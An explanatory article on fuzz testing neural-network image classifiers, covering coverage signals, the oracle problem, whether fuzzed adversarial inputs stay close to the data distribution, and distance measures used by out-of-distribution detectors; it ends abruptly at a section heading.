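# Fuzz testing and adversarial inputs that stay close to the data distribution

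## Fuzz testing, adversarial inputs and the data distribution

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, finds faults in software by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Programmers developed it for ordinary code such as file readers and command-line tools. Since about 2017, researchers have adapted it to machine-learning models, mainly neural networks that classify images, where a failure is usually a wrong answer rather than a crash. The fuzzer takes an input that the model handles correctly, alters it slightly, and keeps altering the promising versions until the model gets one wrong.

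How much such a failure matters depends partly on the input that caused it. A digit reader that misreads an ordinary handwritten 7 will fail its users in daily work, but misreading a picture unlike any it would receive in use may matter only to an attacker. Researchers disagree about which kind of input fuzzing tends to produce, partly because they use "close to the data" to mean different things.

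### Fuzzing of ordinary programs

Fuzz testing takes its name from fuzz, a program that Miller, Fredriksen and So describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They wrote it after one of them logged in over a telephone line during a storm, and the stray characters that line noise added to his commands crashed basic programs. Fuzz generated streams of random characters, which they fed to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On each version, they crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities. They counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct.

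That coarse criterion keeps the effort of fuzzing low. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "bug oracle" for whatever determines that a run has failed. When the failure is a crash, detecting it takes almost no effort, because nobody needs to know the right output to see that the program has stopped working.

A program that expects structured input usually rejects purely random characters at the first check. Many fuzzers therefore start from a seed, an existing and usually well-formed input, and mutate it. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) flips bits, adds and subtracts small integers, inserts values that often cause trouble (zero, or the largest integer a variable can hold), and later splices pieces of different files together.

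AFL also measures code coverage, which is how much of the program's code has run on the inputs so far, by recording jumps from one block of code to another. If a mutant triggers a new jump, or repeats a known jump a markedly different number of times than earlier inputs did, AFL adds the mutant to its queue and mutates it in turn. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes the general loop, in which the fuzzer chooses a seed, decides how many mutants to make from it, runs the program on each, saves the mutants that crash it, and adds to the seeds any that did something new without crashing.

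Coverage feedback makes a large difference. AFL's developers tested the fuzzer on GNU patch, a tool that applies lists of changes to text files, starting from a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks of code. Blind mutation raised this to 228 over a comparable number of cycles, while AFL's coverage-guided search reached 1,765. By then AFL had assembled a four-part change list in a format that the tool accepts, although nobody had given it a description of that format. The developers ran this test themselves and on only one program, but the result explains why later researchers wanted something like coverage for neural networks.

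Ordinary fuzzing deliberately goes beyond the space of expected inputs, and Manès and colleagues make this part of their definition. A file reader should reject a corrupt file without crashing, so a corrupt file is a fair test. It is much less clear what a digit classifier should do with a picture that contains no digit.

### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

A neural network's code mostly multiplies its input by stored numbers, called weights, applies simple functions to the results and passes them to the next layer. A picture of a cat and a picture of a truck therefore run through essentially the same lines. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) write in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* that conventional software has explicit control logic, whereas a trained model's decisions are implicit in its structure and parameters. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang,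 Harman and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100 percent code coverage. After such an input, a fuzzer that kept only the mutants reaching new code would keep none.

Fuzzers for neural networks therefore use a different coverage signal, a measure of how much of the model's internal behavior the tests have exercised. They commonly record which neurons have become active and treat a newly activated neuron like a new branch in the code. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) draws this analogy explicitly.

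Testers also can't rely on crashes to reveal failures. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts a network with a square-root function, which should raise an error when it receives a negative number. A network accepts any array of numbers of the right shape, so an animal classifier that receives a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal. The tester has to decide whether the answer is wrong.

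### The oracle problem

A tester needs to know the right answer to call another one wrong, and a new mutant has no label. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. People could label every mutant by hand, but that is slow and expensive, and automatic generation was supposed to avoid that expense.

Testers can get around the problem by checking a relation between two outputs, without knowing the correct value of either. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function. Since sin(x) equals sin(π − x), a program that returns different values for the two contains an error. Testers of self-driving software use the same idea when they require the steering angle to stay roughly constant after they add fog or rain to a road scene.

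Tests of classifiers usually assume that a small change to an input leaves its correct label unchanged. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this assumption. Let x be a test input with known correct label O(x), and let t(x, p) be the altered input, where p specifies the kind and amount of change. The tester places a similarity constraint on p that is strict enough to be confident that t(x, p) still has the label O(x). If p meets the constraint and the model's prediction for t(x, p) differs from O(x), the model has failed the test.

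If the constraint is too loose, the altered image may have turned into something else, and the model's "error" may be the correct answer. A constraint that is too tight limits the tester to small variations on each seed. Recent work still relies on the assumption that altered images keep their original labels. For example, *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts with test images that the network classifies correctly, applies changes such as brightness, fog and motion blur, and counts each resulting misclassification as a fault.

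Riccio and Tonella measured how often generated images keep the label of the seed image. They ran five test generators on collections of images and showed the results to 220 crowd workers, two per image. On handwritten digits, DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to the pixels, preserved the label in 99 percent of its valid outputs, while Sinvad, which alters the internal variables of an image-generating model, preserved it in 58 percent. On photographs of house numbers, the average across the five tools fell to 38 percent, and Sinvad's figure fell to 9 percent. Sinvad's pictures often looked like real house numbers, but the digit had changed; in one case the seed was a 5 and people saw a 1. The exact percentages may not apply more widely, because each tool was tested on only 100 images from each of these two collections and every seed was a 5. Still, the low figures show that testers can't assume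 a generated image keeps its seed's label.

### Adversarial inputs and the data distribution

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. A fuzzer creates inputs by repeatedly mutating an existing one, and a fuzzed input is adversarial when it causes such an output. Attackers also create many adversarial inputs without fuzzing, for example by directly calculating the change that does the most damage.

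The definition covers where an input comes from and how it affects the model, but not whether the input looks unusual. Discussing that requires the idea of a data distribution, the probability distribution assumed to have produced the training data. For handwritten digits, we can imagine a process that picks a writer at random, asks for a digit and scans the page. It would produce some images often, some rarely and most conceivable arrangements of pixels practically never. An input is in-distribution if this process could plausibly produce it and out-of-distribution if not. Nobody can observe the distribution itself, so any such judgment depends on an estimate from a finite sample and a threshold that somebody has chosen.

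A model's accuracy is also defined relative to the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability that the model's label matches the true one for an input from this distribution. A network can score very high on that measure and still mislabel inputs close to many of its training images, if the distribution rarely produces those inputs. A separate property, local adversarial robustness, covers such cases. A model has it at a given input if its answer stays the same for every altered version within a set distance. A fuzzer can disprove robustness by finding one altered version within that distance that changes the answer, but failing to find one doesn't prove the model is robust, because the fuzzer may have missed it.

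Writers on testing often expect failures to lie at the edge of the data distribution or beyond it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish natural inputs, which belong to the data distribution of a practical application, from adversarial ones, which may not. Vekariya and colleagues look for "corner cases", which they describe as rare inputs in regions of low probability. Testers still have to measure where a given fuzzer's outputs fall, and the result depends on how they define "close" to the distribution.

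### Three meanings of "close to the data"

An altered image can be near its seed, meaning that it differs little from the image that was mutated. It can be likely under the data distribution, which depends on the whole population of images rather than on one seed. It can also be valid for the task, meaning that it belongs to the task and has a correct answer. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels, a definition that does not refer to the training data.

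A fuzzed input can be close to its seed and valid but still unlikely under the data distribution. Suppose the seed is a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grayscale digits, each centered on a black background, and we add faint gray noise to every pixel. The result is close to its seed because each pixel has moved only a few steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and it is valid because anyone would read it as a 7. But an image with a speckled background is unlikely to come from the same source as MNIST's digits, whose backgrounds are black.

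Riccio and Tonella found this pattern when they compared human judgment with two automatic checkers built on variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that compress an image to a few variables and then rebuild it. A VAE rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an out-of-distribution input. When the two human assessors agreed about one of DLFuzz's noisy digits, they always accepted it. The stricter checker accepted 37 percent of DLFuzz's digits and the other accepted most of them, so whether a digit counted as in-distribution depended heavily on the checker.

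A 7 in a handwriting style that none of MNIST's writers used, perhaps with an unfamiliar hook and a bar through the stem, is still a 7. But it may be far from every seed when compared pixel by pixel, and a model of the training data may rate it as very unlikely. The same study includes a similar case, in which a tool called DeepJanus redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines that looked nothing like the color photographs in the collection. One checker accepted none of the redrawn images and the other accepted 1 percent, while people judged 61 percent of them valid, again leaving out the images on which the assessors disagreed. A fuzzer that takes only small steps from its seeds is unlikely to reach such inputs, even if they would be useful tests.

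A checker can also accept an input that means nothing to a person. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, both checkers accepted all 20 of Sinvad's images. The human assessors agreed with each other on only ten of these, and judged four of the ten to show no real-world object. The textures resembled those in the training photographs, but the images were incoherent as a whole. Four images are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a checker can accept an image with realistic fine detail even when the whole picture has no correct label.

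Small steps do not guarantee validity either, because they add up. DeepXplore, another tool in the comparison, can brighten or darken a digit until the image is almost entirely white or black. On its handwritten digits, both checkers accepted all 18 images that people had rejected, and each rejected at least 60 of the 75 that people had accepted. This was an extreme case. Across all tools and collections, the checkers matched people's judgments on 78 percent of images, so likelihood under the data distribution is a usable stand-in for validity only in some settings.

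The literature uses "valid" both for inputs that are in-distribution and for inputs that a human would accept. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) judges validity with a generative model of the data, so "valid" there effectively means "in-distribution". By that standard, all three test-generation techniques it examined produced a significant number of invalid inputs, which falsely inflated the coverage scores. This test could reject the noisy 7 even though a human would accept it. A reported share of "invalid" inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged them.

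The right kind of closeness depends on the tester's purpose. Vekariya and colleagues drop strict limits on the distance from the seed, because fog or a change in light alters the whole image but is a condition that a car's camera may encounter. Someone studying attacks has more reason to care about small changes, or about inputs that a monitoring system would classify as ordinary data.

The central question about fuzzing a model is thus whether the failures it finds resemble ordinary data, and in which of these senses. The answer affects whether a detector that compares inputs with the training data can pick out the fuzzed ones. The detector may be able to flag an input that mutation has pushed out of the distribution, such as the speckled 7. If the fuzzed input is as plausible as any other draw, the comparison gives no grounds for flagging it. The detector may also wrongly flag the 7 in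 a new handwriting style, an unfuzzed input that the network reads correctly.

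## How a fuzzer searches a neural network for failures

Whether a fuzzed input stays near the data depends on how the fuzzer alters inputs and which altered inputs it keeps for further mutation. Fuzzers for neural networks took this basic procedure from AFL and similar tools. A network's output, unlike that of most ordinary programs, changes smoothly with its input, so a fuzzer can calculate which small change to each pixel would alter the output most. Some fuzzers do this, while others try random changes and use the coverage signal to choose which results to keep.

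### The fuzzing loop

In outline, a coverage-guided fuzzer for a classifier works like this:

```
queue    <- seeds that the model classifies correctly
failures <- empty list
covered  <- behavior that the seeds already exercise

repeat until the budget runs out:
    x <- choose an input from queue
    m <- number of mutations to give x
    repeat m times:
        y <- mutate(x)
        answer, activations <- run the model on y
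        if answer is wrong:
            add y to failures
        else if activations add anything to covered:
            add y to queue
            update covered
```

Suppose the queue holds a handwritten 7 that the network classifies correctly. The fuzzer makes 20 mutants of it, slightly brightening, blurring or tilting the image for each one. If the network classifies a mutant as a 1, the fuzzer records a failure, on the assumption that the picture still shows a 7. If the network still classifies the mutant as a 7 but one of its neurons responds in a way that no earlier input produced, the fuzzer adds the mutant to the queue and can mutate it further later. The fuzzer discards the rest.

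A failure can therefore end up far from its original seed unless the fuzzer also limits the total change.

### Four early fuzzers

DeepXplore (2017) introduced neuron coverage and avoids the oracle problem by running several networks built for the same task. If they disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024), in *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, describe DeepXplore's search as a joint optimization that raises neuron coverage while reducing agreement among the networks. The search uses the gradient of a score, which is a list with one number per pixel for how quickly the score would rise if that pixel became brighter. The fuzzer adjusts the pixels to raise the score, then recalculates the gradient.

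DLFuzz (2018) also follows gradients but needs only one network, because it compares that network's outputs on the altered and original images. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes this kind of mutation as a tiny, imperceptible change that increases both neuron coverage and the number of wrong outputs. Both gradient-based tools include coverage in the score they optimize, whereas the loop above checks coverage after the mutation.

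*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) stays closer to AFL. It mutates images by adding random noise, with an optional limit on how far each pixel may move from its original value. It strongly favors recent additions to the queue when choosing the next input, since an input's weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of time since it joined. The user defines what counts as a failure. To measure coverage, TensorFuzz records activations (the numbers that neurons pass on), often only in the last layer or the one before it. It keeps a mutant if the distance between its activations and the most similar earlier record exceeds a preset value.

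*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) mutates images mostly with changes that resemble ordinary variation in photographs, instead of random noise. It uses eight transformations: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. The fuzzer picks among them at random, within limits meant to keep the picture recognizable, and gives more mutations to images that have changed less so far. It selects images in batches. The selection probability is 1 − f/γ, or a preset minimum if that is higher, where f is the number of times the batch has already been fuzzed and γ is a constant. With γ set to 20, a new batch has probability 1 and a batch fuzzed five times has probability 0.75. DeepHunter stores failing mutants separately and does not mutate them again.

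| Fuzzer | How it mutates | Uses gradients | What counts as a failure | How it uses coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes pixels to raise a joint score | Yes | Several networks disagree | Includes neuron coverage in the score |
| DLFuzz | Changes pixels faintly to raise a joint score | Yes | The answer differs from that on the original | Includes neuron coverage in the score |
| TensorFuzz | Adds random noise | No | A condition that the user sets | Keeps mutants whose activations are far from earlier ones |
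| DeepHunter | Applies randomly chosen image transformations | No | The answer differs from that on the original | Keeps batches that reach new neuron behavior |

### What the coverage signals measure

DeepHunter can use several coverage signals, most of which come from DeepGauge, a set of measures that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018. To compute them, the tester first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. For a network with N neurons and a given set of test inputs, the four most common signals are:

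- Neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one input) / N.
- k-multisection neuron coverage = (bins reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × N), where the bins divide each neuron's training range into k equal parts.
- Neuron boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their training range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × N).
- Strong neuron activation coverage = (neurons pushed above their training range) / N.

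If a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, the bins run from 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on. Three test images that produce activations of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five bins, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is 60 percent. A fourth image produces an activation of 12, which lies outside all the bins. It leaves k-multisection coverage unchanged but raises strong activation coverage for this neuron from 0 to 1 and boundary coverage from 0 to one half. An activation of 5 would fill an empty bin and leave the other two measures unchanged.

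A fuzzer guided by a boundary measure keeps mutants that push the network outside the range seen in training. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, fuzzing raised average boundary coverage across seven networks from 0.4 percent for the seeds to 10.8 percent.

New ordinary images sometimes produce activations outside the training range, because the training data are only a sample, so such an activation does not prove that an image is out-of-distribution. FuzzInsight (Vekariya and colleagues, 2026) measured boundary coverage of about 2 percent for MNIST's test images and 15 to 18 percent for the failures that its fuzzers produced from them. Strong activation coverage was about 3 percent for the test images and 25 to 27 percent for the failures. Part of the gap may come from the size of the sets, since adding images never lowers coverage, but the failures' higher coverage fits Dola and colleagues'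 finding that invalid inputs inflate coverage scores.

A different weakness of neuron coverage is that a few inputs can exhaust it. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen MNIST images activated nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. Once coverage stops rising, the loop keeps no new mutants. Xie and colleagues had a similar problem with ResNet-20, which sorts small color photographs into ten categories. After 24 batches, neuron coverage stopped rising, at only 10.8 percent. The fuzzer's queue stopped growing, so every later mutant was a single transformation away from an image already in the queue, and the fuzzer found no failures. With the other signals, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures on the same network.

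### Why random noise rarely works

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Suppose the shortest step to a wrong answer lies in one particular direction. The squared components of a random step of length δ add up to δ², and on average each of the 784 dimensions has an equal share. The typical component along any given direction is therefore δ/√784, or about 1/28 of the step's length. Half of random steps point away from the wrong answer, and the rest must typically be about 28 times as long as the shortest step to get equally far toward it. For a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the factor is about 388.

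Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a bound on the chance of success. They assume that near the image, the boundary between the right and wrong answer is flat and lies at distance ε. If we draw a random point from a ball of radius δ around the image, where δ is at least ε, then

P(the answer changes) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

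where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 784 and noise up to five times as large as the shortest attack, the bound is about 6 in 100 million. With noise up to ten times as large, it is about 1 in 100. For any fixed ratio of noise to attack, the chance shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

They also tested the effect on real networks. For three image collections, they trained networks to tell two categories apart. For ImageNet, they used existing networks that choose among 1,000 categories. They searched for a small adversarial change to each image by following gradients, and recorded the size of that change. When this attack succeeded, they gave the image 2,000 random perturbations, up to a set multiple of that size, and checked whether any changed the network's answer. The table gives results for test images, or validation images for ImageNet. The last three columns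 cover only images for which the gradient attack succeeded.

| Images | Fooled by a gradient attack | Fooled by noise up to 2× as large | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (grayscale clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

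Random noise succeeded more often at the fivefold level than a flat boundary would allow. Fashion MNIST images also have 784 pixels, so the bound implies that 2,000 draws would succeed on about 0.01 percent of them, far below the 13 percent observed. Real boundaries curve, and the gradient search may have missed a closer point on the boundary for some images. The theorem therefore explains why noise is weak, but it can't be used to predict how often noise will succeed on a given network.

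Noise strong enough to cause failures also degrades the image. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, the noise made an airplane hard to recognize, but the network still classified the image correctly. A fuzzer that only increased the noise until the network failed would produce images that were no longer close to the data, by any of the three meanings of "close".

Gradients solve the problem by giving the direction in which to move each pixel so that the effects add up. If g₁ to g₇₈₄ are the pixels' gradients and each pixel moves by a small amount h in the helpful direction, the score changes by about h × (|g₁| + … + |g₇₈₄|). If each pixel moves by h in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is h × √(g₁² + … + g₇₈₄²). When all the gradients are equal in size, the guided change has 28 times the effect without moving any pixel further. Gradient-based tools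 can therefore produce failing images that people can hardly tell from the original.

Without gradients, a fuzzer has to make progress by selecting among random steps. Random steps tend to cancel, so 100 of them typically move an image only ten times as far as one. A coverage-guided fuzzer can build a large change out of small ones by keeping the steps that produced new behavior and discarding the others. But coverage measures only whether behavior is new, and new behavior may not lead to a failure. Guo and colleagues identify the link between new behavior and failures as the assumption underlying coverage-guided testing.

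Odena and Goodfellow's experiments support the assumption for some kinds of failure. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless numerical formula, but no MNIST image made the formula fail. TensorFuzz found an input that produced an invalid number in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradients help little here because no score measures how close an ordinary number is to becoming invalid.

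Another test in the TensorFuzz paper compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found disagreements near about 70 percent of the images it was tried on. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. The test capped the change to each pixel because, as the paper notes, disagreements about meaningless images with no correct label are less interesting.

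Random changes such as rotations or shifts in brightness work better than pixel noise. They change many pixels in a coordinated way, so the argument about random directions does not apply to them. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues ran DeepHunter on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, with 500 seeds and 2,000 rounds. It found 390 failures even with the coverage signal switched off, and 2,096 with neuron coverage switched on.

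### Which coverage signal works best

In that LeNet-4 test, fuzzing guided by any of the signals found more failures than unguided fuzzing. Neuron coverage led to the most failures. Top-k coverage, which tracks the most active neurons in each layer, was second with 2,032, followed by strong activation coverage with 1,858, boundary coverage with 1,743 and k-multisection coverage with 1,124.

The ranking does not hold for larger networks. When Xie and colleagues compared six signals on seven networks, neuron coverage again led on LeNet-4 but found the fewest failures overall, about 19,500. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage each found about 49,000. On larger networks, the signals that favor leaving the training range were among the more productive, which makes it harder to treat the failures as a fair sample of what the network would get wrong in ordinary use.

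CoDoFuzz, the fuzzer of Gupta and colleagues, uses a signal that ignores the neurons and looks only at the network's answer and its confidence. They observed that a network is usually very confident when it classifies an image correctly, while its confidence varies widely when it is wrong. Their signal, co-domain coverage, uses a grid with one row for each of the N categories and one column for each of M equal ranges of confidence:

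co-domain coverage = (cells with at least one input) / (N × M).

If the network classifies a ship as a truck with a probability of 0.689 and the grid has ten columns, the image goes into the "truck" row, in the column from 0.6 to 0.7. Each cell accepts a limited number of images, which was ten in the experiments. Once the cells for confident answers are full, the fuzzer keeps only mutants with less common outputs. An image can land in a new cell without pushing any neuron outside the range seen in training, so filling the grid does not directly favor extreme activations.

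Gupta and colleagues compared co-domain coverage with ten other signals on six image collections, using DeepHunter's mutation method and repeating each experiment with five sets of seeds. Co-domain coverage led to the most misclassified images on all six. On MNIST it led to an average of 1,487, compared with 842 for the next best signal, and on ImageNet 5,206, compared with 3,143.

For these numbers, Gupta and colleagues counted only the images that the fuzzer kept based on each signal. Neuron coverage averaged one misclassified image on MNIST by this count, while Xie and colleagues, who recorded every failing mutant, found thousands with the same signal. Co-domain coverage is evidently good at retaining failures for a test collection, but the comparison does not establish that it makes the fuzzer generate more of them.

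FuzzInsight tests more broadly how much these choices matter. Vekariya and colleagues ran every combination of seven coverage signals and three ways of choosing seeds on four image collections, for a total of 84 configurations. Each run lasted 15,000 rounds and used every correctly classified test image as a seed, which gave between 7,400 and 24,166 seeds per collection.

Three of the seven signals are neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage. The other four measure how unusual the values in the network's final layer are compared with those for training images. One of them, latent space class dispersion, measures how far a mutant's final-layer values are from the average for training images in its category. The fuzzer keeps a mutant if it scores higher than its parent on the chosen measure. Such a search is designed to move away from the training data, at least as the network represents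 them.

Fuzzers guided by different signals reached similar levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a fuzzer guided by class dispersion reached 79.8 percent k-multisection coverage, while one that pursued k-multisection coverage directly reached 75.8 percent. One likely reason for the similarity is that all the configurations shared the same mutations, which limit the inputs any of them can generate.

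The signals differed much more in running time. Class dispersion took an average of 128 minutes per collection, neuron coverage about 19 hours, and k-multisection coverage more than two days. K-multisection coverage took so long because the fuzzer had to track 1,500 bins for every neuron. Vekariya and colleagues reasonably recommend the faster signals. But they did not include a run without any coverage signal, so we can't tell from their results how much the guidance contributed.

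### Seeds and speed

The choice of seeds mattered more than the choice of signal. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of starting images that led to at least one failure. The share averaged 7 percent with TensorFuzz's rule, which favors recent additions, because the fuzzer kept mutating descendants of the same few images. DeepHunter's rule, which makes an image less likely to be chosen each time it is used, raised the share to 65 percent. Their own method, equalized sampling, stops choosing descendants of a starting image after about 100 selections and reached 78 percent. It outperformed DeepHunter on traffic signs, 83 to 65 percent, but there was almost no difference on house numbers.

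A narrow choice of seeds also lowers a network's accuracy when developers retrain it on the failures. After retraining on failures found with TensorFuzz's rule, accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 21 percentage points on average, and by 43 points on CIFAR-100. With equalized sampling, it barely changed on average. Averaged over the coverage signals, retraining raised accuracy on fuzzed images from 3 to 80 percent. The starting figure was low by design, because all the images had fooled the fuzzed network. The fuzzed images used to test each retrained network came from other signals but the same kinds of mutation, so the gain may not extend to failures of a different kind.

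The number of mutants that a fuzzer can try also matters. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves the whole loop onto the graphics processor, mutating and checking many images at once. Each test pairs an image with a permitted range for every pixel and requires the network's answer to stay the same within those ranges. The fuzzer follows gradients in about half its rounds, on average, and otherwise adds random noise or pushes pixels toward the edge of their ranges. Unlike DeepHunter, it puts failing mutants back in the queue. When it chooses what to mutate next, it weights a failure ten times as heavily as a gain in coverage.

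Zhang and Sui, who developed this method, compared it with a version that handles one image at a time, which they wrote as a stand-in for DeepHunter. They gave the batch version 60 seconds in total for each network and the single-image version 60 seconds for every image. On CIFAR-100, the batch version tried more than 500 mutants per second, compared with 15 for the single-image version, and found about 61,000 failures, compared with 14,600. It also found about four times as many on traffic signs, but only 1.4 to 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Scaling each pixel's step to its permitted range, instead of using one step size for all pixels, increased the number of failures found by 2 to 9 percent.

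On the traffic signs, both versions reached 100 percent neuron coverage, so coverage cannot explain the fourfold difference. Zhang and Sui attribute it mainly to the higher number of attempts. The roughly 75,000 failures in that test came from fewer than 50 starting images, or more than 1,500 per image, and many may be near-copies that expose the same weakness. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many different faults a network has, or how much of the data distribution they affect.

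## Measures of distance and density

Testers need a measure of closeness to find out whether the failing inputs a fuzzer finds resemble ordinary data. Some measures compare an input with its seed, some compare it with the training data, and others compare two sets of inputs.

### Distance from the seed

Let s be the seed and y the fuzzed input, with sᵢ and yᵢ the values of feature i, such as the brightness of one pixel. Three distances are common:

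- L0 = the number of features for which yᵢ ≠ sᵢ
- L2 = √(Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)²)
- L∞ = the largest |yᵢ − sᵢ|

L0 counts the changed features, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. TensorFuzz can optionally cap how much each pixel may change in value, which is a limit on L∞. The table compares three changes to a 28 × 28 image of a digit with pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

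| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 8 | 784 | 224 | 8 |
| One pixel changes by 224 | 1 | 224 | 224 |
| A white stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, moves sideways by one pixel | 40 | 1,613 | 255 |

The first two changes have the same L2 distance, although one is faint noise and the other a single bright dot. The third change is the hardest to notice, but its L2 distance is seven times as large. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-pixel shift as its example of why L2 distance between pixels is misleading.

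Researchers often compare images by their features, the numbers that one of a neural network's last layers computes from each image. Distances between features tend to match human judgments of similarity better than distances between pixels do, but they depend on the network. Naeem and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet photographs gave less sensible results for MNIST digits than one with random weights. If the features come from the network under attack, a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in features, because the attacker chose the pixel change to alter that network's output.

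None of the three distances uses the training data, so none can show whether a mutant is in-distribution.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average training input, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. For an input x,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Some papers leave out the square root, so their values are the squares of these.

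Suppose the data have two features, height and arm span, each standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2 × 0.95 × x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − 0.95²).

The points (1, 1), a tall person with long arms, and (1, −1), a tall person with short arms, are both √2, or about 1.41, from the mean in L2 distance. For (1, 1), D² is 0.1/0.0975, so D is about 1.0. For (1, −1), D² is 3.9/0.0975 = 40, so D is about 6.3. D differs because the data have a standard deviation of 1.40 along the line on which both features rise together, but only 0.22 at right angles to it. If the features follow a normal distribution, the density at (1, −1) is about 290 million times lower than at (1, 1).

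A check on each feature alone passes both points, because every coordinate is only one standard deviation from its mean. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that monitoring dimensions one at a time likewise misses anomalies that break the normal relationships among them. A fuzzer can therefore keep each feature within its usual range and still produce very unlikely inputs.

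Mahalanobis distance misses any structure that a mean and a covariance matrix can't describe. If half the training images are handwritten 1s and half are 7s, the mean is a blurred mixture. That mixture has a distance of zero, although nobody would write it. Detectors for classifiers usually reduce this problem by computing a mean for each category and taking the distance to the nearest one, with a single covariance matrix for all categories. The problem can remain within a category, though, because 7s with and without a crossbar can form two clusters.

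Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the assumptions behind this category-by-category version on networks trained on ImageNet. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of ordinary images. With features from one network, it wrongly accepted 58.2 percent of an out-of-distribution collection. With features from another network, which was slightly less accurate at classification, it wrongly accepted 31.3 percent. In the first network, the spread of the features differed much more between categories, and extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. Images with small feature values received small distances whether or not they belonged to the distribution, which helps explain why plain black or single-color images often pass such detectors. Rescaling each image's feature vector to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

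### Nearest-neighbor distance

Nearest-neighbor distance needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For an input x,

r_k(x) = the distance from x to its k-th nearest training input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) computes this distance from a network's features, again rescaled to length 1, and flags an input if the distance exceeds a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the reference data. With 10,000 reference images and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the tester computes r_k for each image, sorts the results and takes the 9,500th smallest as the threshold.

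A single threshold treats crowded and sparse regions alike, so the detector may flag a rare but genuine handwriting style and accept an odd input near a crowded region. With k = 1, one corrupted training image is enough to make similar corrupted inputs look normal, while a large k makes small but genuine groups look abnormal.

Nearest-neighbor distance is also poor at detecting small changes. By the triangle inequality, r_k(y) is at most r_k(s) plus the distance between y and s. Suppose a 7 has a nearest-neighbor distance of 1,500 in pixels, and a fuzzer changes each pixel by 8. The mutant's distance can then be at most 1,724, which may be perfectly ordinary for the collection. Mahalanobis distance can react much more strongly to the same change. If a background pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data, a change of 8 moves it by 16 standard deviations. (If a pixel never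 varies at all, Σ has no inverse, and testers have to drop the pixel or add a little artificial variance.)

### VAE reconstruction probability

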